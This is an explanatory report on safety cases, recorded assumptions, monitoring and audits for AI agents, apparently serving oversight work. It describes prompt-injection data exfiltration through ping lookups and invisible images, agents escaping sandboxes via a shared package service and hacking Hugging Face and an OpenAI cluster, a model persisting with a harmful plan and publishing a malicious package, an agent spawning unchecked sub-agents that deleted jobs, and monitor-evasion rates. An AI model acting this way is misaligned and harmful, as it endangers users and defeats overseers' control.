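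These proposals would produce a good description of what an agent could reach and how. To explain the two 2026 cases, a reviewer would also need to know what people believed about that access, who was responsible for that belief, when anyone last tested it, and what should have prompted them to check it again. Anthropic could have attached this information to each evaluation's configuration, and UK AISI could have attached it to each approval of internet access. This would have taken four short lines per test, a small addition to the millions of transcripts the reviewers had to search.

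## Safety cases for AI agents and the assumptions in them

Reviewers can also use information about an agent's access before anything goes wrong. In a safety case, an assumption such as "the agent cannot reach the internet" is a premise of the argument, and the conclusion is no more reliable than that premise.

### The support agent's safety case

Written out as claims, arguments and evidence, part of a safety case for the retailer's support agent might look like this:

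- Claim C: the agent cannot send customer data to an outside server, even if somebody tricks it.
- Argument: data could leave the sandbox directly or through another machine, so C holds if neither route exists.
- Claim C1: there is no direct route (assumption A2). Evidence: the blocking rule in the configuration file, and two failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 3 March.
- Claim C2: no internal service forwards traffic to the internet (assumption A3). Evidence: none.

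A3 enters the argument at C2, which has no supporting evidence. Before C2 can support the argument, someone who knows the network has to list every service the sandbox can reach, and an engineer has to try to send a message out through each one using the agent's credentials.

Testing only ordinary web requests would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code in which instructions hidden in a file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in an address for `ping`, a common network command. To find that address, the computer sent a lookup request, which carried the keys to the attacker's server. If the retailer's own name server forwards such lookups, A3 is false, even if every attempt to load a web page fails.

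The argument also assumes that data can only leave from the sandbox, which the team never wrote down. In another attack in the same paper, planted instructions made ChatGPT's Mac app display an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data, so fetching the image delivered the data to the attacker. If the retailer's chat window displays images, somebody could plant similar instructions in an order note, and the customer's browser would then send out the order details. C would be false even though A2 and A3 were true. This defeater undermines the reasoning, so the team could not have found it by testing A2 and A3 more thoroughly.

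Under the method for building AI safety cases that Lee and colleagues set out in January 2026, C would count as an *access-limited* claim. A *tool-use limited* claim would be that the agent can call only approved tools. Both depend on controls outside the model, whereas an *intrinsic* claim depends on the model itself, such as its refusal to pass on a customer's address. For claims about limits on what a system can do, Lee and colleagues expect reviewers to inspect the mechanism or try to defeat it. A reviewer who only read the retailer's configuration file would have inspected the mechanism for A2, but would not have inspected or tried to defeat the one for A3.

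Lee and colleagues' templates also require each safety case to state the quality of its evidence and the changes that should prompt a new check. They added these requirements after reviewing 112 studies, many of which did not specify how recent, independent or reproducible the evidence was. No more than 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. Lee and colleagues illustrated the method with a government system for evaluating tenders. The example shows how to fill in the templates but not whether they lead to better decisions.

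### RobotCorp's coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) develops a much larger safety case. In it, RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people, wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The safety case concentrates on scheming, where the agent secretly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5, an older Google model, for the agent because Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming for it.

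RobotCorp could not simply reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, partly because the argument covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of car and railway components already do.

RobotCorp's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Half of this allowance goes to harm from human malice, a quarter to mistakes, and a quarter (1 in 40,000) to scheming. The team then divides scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems, such as finance. The claim about the robots' code uses the whole 1 in 40,000 and leaves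 nothing for the other systems, a gap that readers can find only because the argument includes the numbers. The team acknowledges that it has not yet set the allowances at this level.

The claim about RobotCorp's checks on the agent's code applies to one configuration of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent loses the right to merge code and can only propose it until the checks have passed again. This is stricter than the "review when" line in the support agent's record because the agent loses the right to merge even if nobody does the review, though the change still has to be detected.

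Barrett and colleagues also ask for a record of who wrote each tool that RobotCorp uses to check the agent's code, and how the company reviewed that tool. RobotCorp relies on several tools that miss different faults, but if the agent helped to write them, they could all miss the same one. Tools the agent worked on therefore don't count towards the required variety. This record does not cover the tools that the agent calls. For those, the nearest equivalent is a separate record of the agent's permissions, with monitoring results that would show any use outside those permissions.

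The agent must also have no access to the safety case, the review process or the deployment decision, because an agent with access could leave out hazards or overstate the evidence. Barrett and colleagues want this exclusion "enforced and monitored rather than asserted". They record as a defeater against their own claim that the exclusion is so far only a policy, so a breach might go unnoticed. By the same standard, the support agent's A2 is enforced but not monitored, and A3 is only asserted.

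One assumption from Google DeepMind's safety case was that oversight good enough for human employees would also work on an AI. The RobotCorp team withdrew it because no measurement could have shown it to be wrong. The team now claims that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a minimum share of malicious changes made by an adversary who codes as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. Testers could measure the share caught by planting such changes, but the team has not yet set the minimum. The old assumption stays in the document, marked as withdrawn, much as teams keep superseded architecture decision records.

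Nearly all the evidence for the new controls is still "to be gathered". The team could not justify deploying the agent, so it asked instead whether RobotCorp should pay for more controls and testing. Its safety case is a useful model for organising assumptions, but not evidence that such an agent would be safe.

### What agent threat models trust

RobotCorp's team assumes that the model may be working against the company. Other threat models for agents differ on this, and a safety case that uses a threat model also relies on its assumptions about what can be trusted.

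*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) analyses agents that inherit credentials and network access from the cloud machines they run on. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents software that vets tools and then approves or refuses individual calls to them. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's applications. The table compares the assumptions in these three papers with those in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for enforcing security outside the model.

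| | The model | The tools | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel | Means well but makes mistakes, and attackers can mislead it | Work correctly but give the agent too much authority | The underlying machines, interfaces and workflows |
| Ravindran and Deochake | Nobody has tampered with its weights, but hostile text can mislead it | May be hostile and have misleading descriptions | The operating system, the hardware and ToolGuardian itself |
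| Zhu and colleagues | Not trusted | The agent can reach them only through the gateway | The gateway and the controls that administrators use |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Not trusted, and may attack the sandbox | Mostly not trusted | The operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and the monitor that checks each action |

Even if the model has no harmful intent, as Goel assumes, his results justify tight permissions. He gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of four situations. Without extra protections, it did something unsafe in 40% to 100% of the runs, depending on the situation. In the mildest case, it ran shell commands when it only needed to read and write files. But a safety case that makes Goel's assumption would not cover an agent that persists with a harmful plan, as Mythos 5 did in the summer's tests.

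All four threat models assume that the enforcement works. Every argument rests on some assumptions, but in the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search, agents got around the isolation meant to confine them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used a shared service for downloading software packages to get past network restrictions and to communicate between sandboxes meant to be separate. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

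The paper argues that this does not prove containment is futile, because the designers had not sufficiently protected shared services and indirect routes. That seems right, but it also means the trusted part of a system can be much larger than its designers think. If the support agent can reach the retailer's package mirror, claim C depends on the mirror, even if the team has not listed it.

Enforcement software can also run as its makers intended and still make the wrong decision. In its best configuration for vetting tools, ToolGuardian judged 88% of 16 test tools correctly. A safety case that relied on it would therefore have to assume both that nobody had tampered with the software and that its verdicts were accurate enough.

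The support agent's A4 lists outsiders as the attackers and treats staff and the database server as trusted, but it doesn't mention the model. A more useful version would add that the model may attempt any action its tools allow, and that safety depends on the database, the sandbox and every service the model can reach. A reviewer could then see that a poorly configured internal service is as much of a concern as an attack by a customer.

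### How uncertain assumptions combine

Suppose that a claim needs five assumptions, each 95% likely to be true. Suppose also that they are independent, so finding out whether one is true would tell you nothing about the others. The probability that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Although each assumption looks fairly safe, there is almost a one in four chance that at least one is false. If the team tests two of them so thoroughly that each becomes 99.9% likely, the probability rises to

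0.95³ × 0.999² ≈ 0.86.

Further work on the same two would achieve almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is nearly all about the other three.

It is usually best to test the weakest assumption first. If A3 were only 70% likely to hold and the other four assumptions were each 95% likely, all five would hold with probability 0.57. If testing raised A3 alone to 99.9%, that probability would rise to 0.81, whereas raising two of the stronger assumptions to 99.9% would increase it only to 0.63.

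The multiplication is valid only if the assumptions are independent, and a shared cause can break that independence. For example, an administrator reorganising the retailer's network could remove the blocking rule that A2 relies on and also set up a forwarding service that makes A3 false. Or the team may have accepted both assumptions on the word of one colleague who misunderstood the network.

If a claim needs five assumptions to be true, and each has a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all five hold is about 0.77 if they are independent. A shared cause does not necessarily lower this probability. If the assumptions were always all true or all false together, it would be 0.95. With no information about how they are related, it could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95, so 0.77 is already close to the worst case.

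Shared causes do much more damage when one safeguard is meant to back up another. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time and are independent, both fail together with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 1 in 400. Now suppose that 2 percentage points of each 5% come from a single cause that disables both, such as a mistake by the administrator who manages them. The chance of losing both rises to about 0.021, or 1 in 48. Ariane 5 had this problem in an extreme form, since its backup unit ran the same software as the primary.

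Using a second AI agent as the safeguard can create the same problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that having one AI agent take an action and another review it provides weaker security than using two people. For instance, two copies of the same model could accept the same bad argument. RobotCorp's record of who wrote each checking tool addresses this risk, because it could show that the tools share an author and are less independent than they seem.

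The 95% in these examples is invented, and a team's real estimates may be no better founded. Leveson (2015) gives the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. The assumed likelihood was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, a rate nearly 400 times higher. RobotCorp's team likewise lists the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as an open defeater. Calculations like these can help a team decide what to test next, but they are a poor basis for telling a regulator that an agent is 86% safe. They also leave out any assumption that nobody has listed.

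### Assumptions as warning signs

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, prefers to monitor the assumptions themselves. She thinks most major accidents follow a gradual rise in risk as an organisation relaxes its safeguards, so it should be possible to notice the rise and intervene. A Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) summarises the method in four steps: identify vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop indicators, and plan what to do. A good indicator should reveal whether an assumption was wrong from the start or has become wrong since.

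For the support agent, the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| The database rejects writes (A1) | A daily test write to a dummy row succeeds | Withdraw the credential |
| Nothing in the sandbox can reach the internet (A2 and A3) | A test message from the sandbox arrives at a server that the retailer keeps outside its network | Cut the agent off from the order database |
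| The model and tools are the ones the team tested | The version number or the list of tools differs from the record | Staff check and send every reply until the tests have passed again |

Suppose in September a programmer adds a tool that looks up delivery dates on an internal logistics service. The list of tools no longer matches the record, so staff start sending the replies. The daily test then tries to fetch a page from the outside server through the new service, and the server receives the request. A3 is therefore false, and claim C no longer holds. The team can block the service's outside connections or give up the claim. Without the test, a reviewer might have approved the tool because its description mentioned only delivery dates.

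A change of model needs different checks. The sandbox test doesn't involve the model, so its result still stands. Any evidence that the agent resists trickery is about the old model and no longer applies. A more capable model might also find a route out that the daily test doesn't try, so the team should let the new model attack a copy of the sandbox that has no real data and no connection to the live network. If the supplier changes the model without changing its version number, the version number won't alert the team, and they would have to notice a difference in the agent's behaviour.

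Leveson's account of the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal shows why the third column matters. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. Auditors had found many of the faults that led to the disaster two years earlier, but nobody had made sure the plant fixed them. The retailer could make the same mistake if somebody switched off its daily test because it kept raising false alarms. To prevent this, the person who can switch off the test should not be the one who wants the agent back in service.

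### Safety cases that change with the system

Leveson's method does not require a safety case, but other researchers have built similar monitoring into one. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed safety cases that people maintain throughout a system's life, and gave an example from aviation. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* describes the aim as rechecking, while the system is running, whether the designers' safety assumptions still hold.

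*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), describes conventional safety cases as static arguments for approving a system before it enters service. On that view, having to revise the argument later implies that it was invalid to begin with. This makes sense for a machine that stays the same, but it would be unworkable for an agent whose model and tools may change several times a year. It would also give teams a reason not to revise the argument, because they would have to treat every revision as an admission of failure.

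*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for technical and policy research on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Lee and colleagues describe a later proposal by Cârlan and colleagues to link claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and use software to help revise the argument. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on a safety case about a model's hacking abilities.

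When a measurement changes, somebody still has to work out which claims it affects. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to identify the parts of a safety case affected by a change to the system. For the retailer's new logistics tool, such a method would ideally flag A3 and claim C but not the database tests. It could do so only if somebody had recorded that C depends on which services the sandbox can reach.

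Some assumptions are hard to measure. The retailer can test every day whether a message leaves the sandbox, but not whether its staff are trustworthy. A team may focus on the assumptions it monitors on a dashboard and forget the others, so each unmonitored assumption needs a named person responsible for it and a review date.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to pay more attention to evidence that supports one's views than to evidence against them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it among the problems Leveson sees in safety cases, whose purpose is to argue that a system is safe. Suppose the retailer wants its agent running by Friday, and an engineer tries two outside addresses, sees both attempts fail and records A2 as tested. Someone trying to prove the team wrong would have kept going and might have thought of name lookups.

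The bias could spread to whoever reviews the safety case. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators would adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe, and gives the Nimrod as its example.

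Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace didn't suffer from the same bias "in spades". A message in a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies present the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and that its writer had seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. These are the impressions of experienced people, but a colleague with the same training would find it hard to see an assessor's bias. Civil aerospace is also a less reassuring comparison since the 737 MAX, which Boeing certified under civil aviation rules. But the 737 MAX supports Ladkin's broader point, because regulators can accept a manufacturer's assumptions too readily even when there is no safety case.

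Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms of the method, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

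### Searching for defeaters

The most practical reply is to require people to look for reasons the argument might fail, known as defeaters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that a good safety case must cover why a system may be unsafe as well as why it is safe. RobotCorp's team reviewed the defeaters that others had found in Google DeepMind's safety case, held a group session to think of more, and looked for faults while checking the logic. The resulting table lists 18 defeaters, each with a status and most with a severity rating.

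The team also found that none of four simplifying assumptions in Google DeepMind's argument was close enough to the truth for RobotCorp's purposes. One was that human and AI stealth are equivalent. Three of the assumptions became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

A comparison with British government guidance on malicious employees exposed gaps that the team had missed in its own sessions. RobotCorp's safety case omitted the possibility that the agent might influence employees or help a malicious person reach the company's data. The team had left deliberate misuse to a separate safety case, and acknowledged that this might have been the wrong choice in a real project. People who share assumptions are likely to overlook the same defeaters, so consulting a document or reviewer from another field may be more useful than another meeting of the same team.

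Recording a defeater does not resolve it. One defeater in RobotCorp's table, that the AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, has a severity of "High" and a status of "Acknowledged, unresolved". Leaving it unresolved is acceptable while the company is only deciding whether to fund more work. Before deployment, somebody would need the authority to stop the project because of such an entry, or the table could become the kind of paperwork Leveson warns about.

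### Whether recorded assumptions help reviewers

Reading the rationale may make a reviewer less critical. At RobotCorp, two people must review each safety-relevant code change, and neither may see the agent's explanation until they have read through the code once, because a persuasive explanation could lead them to miss a fault. A human designer's rationale could have the same effect. A reviewer of the support agent might do better to list the ways data could escape before she reads the team's assumptions, and then compare the two lists.

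No study seems to have tested whether recorded assumptions improve reviewers' judgements about safety. Evidence about safety cases in general is also thin. Habli and colleagues found little serious research into whether the effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main earlier investigation of the effectiveness of safety cases relied on published literature and interviews in which people described their own work. Habli and colleagues point out that few other safety methods have been properly tested either, because companies rarely share their data and will not pay to do the same safety work twice to compare methods.

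The experiment by Falessi and colleagues comes closest. Recorded rationale led students to make better design decisions, but the students were not looking for safety faults.

Barrett and colleagues propose a trial in which one group of reviewers sees the agent's explanation of each code change and another doesn't, to find out which group catches more faults. Researchers could adapt this to recorded assumptions by giving every reviewer the support agent's design but only half of them the team's record, then counting how many in each group noticed the untested assumption A3 and how many noticed that data could leave through the chat window. The record would probably help reviewers notice A3, which it lists, but it might make them less likely to notice the chat window leak, which it doesn't mention.

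## Audits and legal duties to record design choices

An auditor usually arrives while the system is still running and its builders are there to answer questions, so she can compare the team's record with what the agent can do that day. Suppose an auditor visits the retailer in November 2026, eight months after the team wrote its record of the support agent.

### Comparing the record with the running system

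According to the record, the agent has a read-only credential. The configuration file that the team showed the auditor may no longer be in use, so she checks the credential's permissions in the live database and then uses the credential to try to change a dummy row. If a coding agent swapped in a read-write credential in June, her change succeeds, and A1 (the assumption that the database rejects writes) is false, though it may have been true in March. The configuration's history should show when the credential changed and who approved the change.

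Agreement between the record and the system proves less. No setting corresponds to A3, the assumption that no internal service forwards traffic to the internet, so the auditor can only ask for a test.

She should also test controls directly instead of counting their alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anyone who counted alerts would have found none and might have been reassured. A harmless test message that the filters should block would have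 quickly exposed the fault. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

To find decisions that nobody recorded, the auditor has to start from the system and work back to the files. She lists every tool, credential, network rule and scheduled job that the support agent depends on, then looks for the record that explains each one. The nightly import of courier data would stand out because the March record mentions it only as the alternative to couriers' websites. The import needs its own internet connection and permission to write to a database, and nobody recorded either. It also brings in text that outsiders wrote, so hostile instructions in a courier's delivery note could reach the agent, even though the team chose the import partly to keep such text out.

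A larger company may have too many changes to check one by one. Suppose that it changed its agents' permissions 200 times in a year, that ten of those changes have no record, and that the auditor picks 20 changes at random. The chance that she misses all ten is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34.

She would do better to check every change that widened an agent's access and sample the rest.

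The same blogger describes a case at Anthropic that such a check might have prevented. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Somebody had once decided that skipping permission checks was acceptable, and nobody had revisited the instruction file that kept this decision in force. The file caused the agent to start further agents with their checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because its monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents.

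### Dates and review triggers

A record dated 3 March is contemporaneous only if the team wrote it then. The auditor can compare the date with the repository's log and look for anachronisms. If the record mentioned the delivery-date tool that a programmer added in September, somebody wrote or edited that part later. She can also check whether the record reached the repository on 3 March, before the agent first answered a customer, and so could have influenced the design. A record that arrived the week after launch could only have explained it. An early date doesn't show that the stated reasons were the real ones.

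The "review when" line gives her something more definite to test. She lists every change in the system's history that should have prompted a review and checks what the team did after each.

| Event | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| June: a coding agent swaps the credential | A programmer approved the edit the same day. Nobody reopened the March decision. |
| September: a programmer adds the delivery-date tool | Staff checked every reply while an engineer tested the tool. The test found a route to the internet, and the team closed it. |
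| October: the supplier updates the model | Nothing. The team learns of the update from the auditor. |
| October: the database starts to hold customers' phone numbers | A meeting note reads "reviewed, no change". |

The team acted properly in September but ignored its own rule in June. In the first October case, it did not know the rule applied, so it needs a way to detect new models more than a reprimand. The phone numbers are harder to judge. She should ask what the reviewers examined, because a three-word note doesn't show whether they did an hour's work or none.

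A missed trigger is easiest to prove when the trigger includes a number. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that the company had completed its latest model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its safety policy. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay did little harm, but outsiders can see both the lapse and the looser rule that followed.

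### What companies' safety frameworks commit them to

Auditors of the largest AI developers can also start from published policies. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks describing how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

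One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. A criterion that a framework didn't mention got 0%, a bare acknowledgement got 10%, and partial treatment with few details got 25%. Higher marks required more detail and firmer commitments, so "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The researchers read only the frameworks, not other documents such as the reports that companies publish with each model.

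| | Median | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing text for each criterion. It suggests that much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their competitors have already written down.

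Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining why they had left some kinds of risk out of their frameworks, which is equivalent to recording a rejected option. They also found commitments that companies had weakened in later versions without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment. Teams that keep superseded architecture decision records avoid this problem with little effort.

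The scores are weak evidence that an assumption is sound. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They give the example of a company that earns marks for defining a danger threshold but sets it too high to be useful. An assumption scored this way would earn credit for being stated in detail. The support agent's A3 is stated clearly but has no evidence behind it, and a scorer who read only the text might not penalise the missing evidence much.

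The scores also don't measure what companies do in practice. xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying report it had promised in its framework, while another company might have strong internal practices that it doesn't publish. The researchers disclose other weaknesses in the comparison. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

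### What Anthropic assumed about access in April

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models. The *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, might act on its own in ways that made serious harm more likely later. Anthropic judged this risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. Several statements in the report concern what the model could access.

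| What Anthropic stated | The limit it acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model has no permission to manage access controls. | It could still attempt most of the harmful actions under consideration. |
| Sandboxes for training and evaluation should not give it general access to the company's clusters. | Sandboxes may sometimes be misconfigured, and a model this capable might escape. |
| Automated monitors check the majority of agents' work inside the company. | They do not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, and there are simple ways to disable them. |
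| A second employee has to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. | The model occasionally gets relatively sensitive internal access. |

This is a better record of assumptions than most of the twelve frameworks seem to contain, because it gives a reason to doubt each statement. Anthropic also chose not to base its case on limited access, writing that access limits alone could not rule out any of the six routes to harm it considered.

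Monitoring therefore had to do more of the work, and Anthropic supported it with a calculation. The company expected that a model which attacked at all would usually do so more than once, giving the monitors several chances. If a model has *n* good opportunities and independently takes each with probability *p*, the chance that it attacks exactly once is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, and even then it is only about 37% for large *n*. In the other 63% of cases, the model never attacks or attacks at least twice. The arithmetic is right, but it helps only if somebody is watching where the attacks take place.

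After its models entered real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic wrote on 31 August that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic had already made half of this admission in the April update. It wrote that its monitors did not cover most evaluations and, four pages later, that the sandboxes might be misconfigured. A reviewer who put the two statements together could have asked what would stop a model in a misconfigured evaluation.

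The passages on monitoring and sandboxes in Anthropic's update did not distinguish environments the company had built from those built by a supplier. The update's six routes to harm concerned the use of models inside the company, and Anthropic set aside customer use because few customers had the model. A test in Irregular's environment was neither ordinary internal work nor customer use, so it was easy to overlook. Breaking into an unrelated company's website was also a different kind of harm from those in the update, which included sabotaging safety research and planting flaws in code to help later models.

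The update was also vague about when Anthropic would review its analysis. Anthropic wrote that it was "likely" to repeat the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change the result. Elsewhere it acknowledged that new internal tools or new software for running agents could bring out previously unseen harmful behaviour, but it did not make these a reason for a new assessment. Because Anthropic had not promised a review, an auditor could not show that it had missed one.

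### The August Risk Report and its reviewers

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. It covers events up to 15 July, eight days before the company began the search that uncovered the hacking incidents. Even so, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in raising its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

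Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its account of monitoring. One monitor checks a quarter of the potentially harmful tool calls that come through the company's most common software for coding agents. It checks 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If a monitor samples each call independently at rate *r*, the chance that it sees at least one of *k* calls is

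1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

For a task with ten calls, the chance of sampling at least one is 94% at the higher rate and only 2% at the lower one. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in the run where it published a malicious package, and at 0.2% the chance of sampling at least one of them would have been about 97%. The monitor might have seen only a harmless step, or accepted the model's explanation. Still, for very long runs, excluding a whole category of work from monitoring does more damage than sampling it at a low rate. The security blogger says that all the cyber incidents behind the new rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This seems doubtful, because UK AISI ran its own tests and the sampling rates describe Anthropic's internal traffic.

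Mowshowitz doubts the claim that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points out that it did not notice its models breaking into real websites until a similar failure at OpenAI prompted it to look. He also credits the company for revealing alarming things it could have kept to itself.

The outside checks have been narrower than the reports. Early in 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. According to the April update, the best of the attack strategies got past the monitor nearly every time. The tester also found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The company had a good reason to withhold the details of its known weaknesses, since future models could learn them from the text, but without those details the public can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

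METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February report. The section covered AI speeding up research, not what agents could access. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can follow how its judgement changed.

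METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR obtained access to internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This access made the work closer to an audit than the February review was. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

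Since 29 April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report. Outside reviewers also need to return after deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. The institute recommends that companies release models in stages and repeatedly renew their authorisation.

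### What the law requires

Anthropic published much of this voluntarily. Legal duties to record design choices apply to fewer systems than one might expect, and they vary in how much they cover an agent's tools.

| | Who has the duty | Reasons and assumptions | Tool access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | How the system interacts with outside hardware and software |
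| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | The same, for the model and its training | Only the kinds of system the model can go into |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Why they consider the risks acceptable, and when that would cease to be true | Where it affects those risks |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | A published framework, and a justification for any important change to it | Where it affects catastrophic risk, including from internal use |

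Annex IV of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring design rationale as software engineers understand it. The provider has to write the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date afterwards, so a reconstruction produced for an inspector would not comply. The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so providers can no longer rely on the original date.

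The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers whose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for them to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. This statement is similar to the "review when" line, although the public may never see it.

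SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework and can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

The retailer's support agent probably falls outside all four. Answering questions about deliveries is not a high-risk use under the EU Act, and the retailer doesn't develop the underlying model. The model's supplier may have to explain how it trained the model, but it can't know which credential the retailer will attach. If the retailer sold an agent that ranked job applicants, Annex IV would require it to document the reasons for the agent's design and the systems the agent connects to, although a read-write credential could do a customer much the same harm in either product.

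### Aviation software and medical devices

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have expected design records for decades. Under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, developers must record why each *derived requirement* exists and pass the requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A derived requirement is one that engineers add during development and that does not follow directly from what the aircraft's designers asked for.

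The nightly import would be a derived requirement. The retailer's business staff asked for an agent that could tell customers where their orders were, and the engineers added the import, which nobody had requested, to avoid opening the network. Under the aviation rule, the engineers would have had to explain it to a safety assessor, who might have noticed that it carries outsiders' text into the database. The rule is a good model for tool access because it covers the choices that a customer or manager is least likely to know about. It also takes much less work than recording the reasons for everything.

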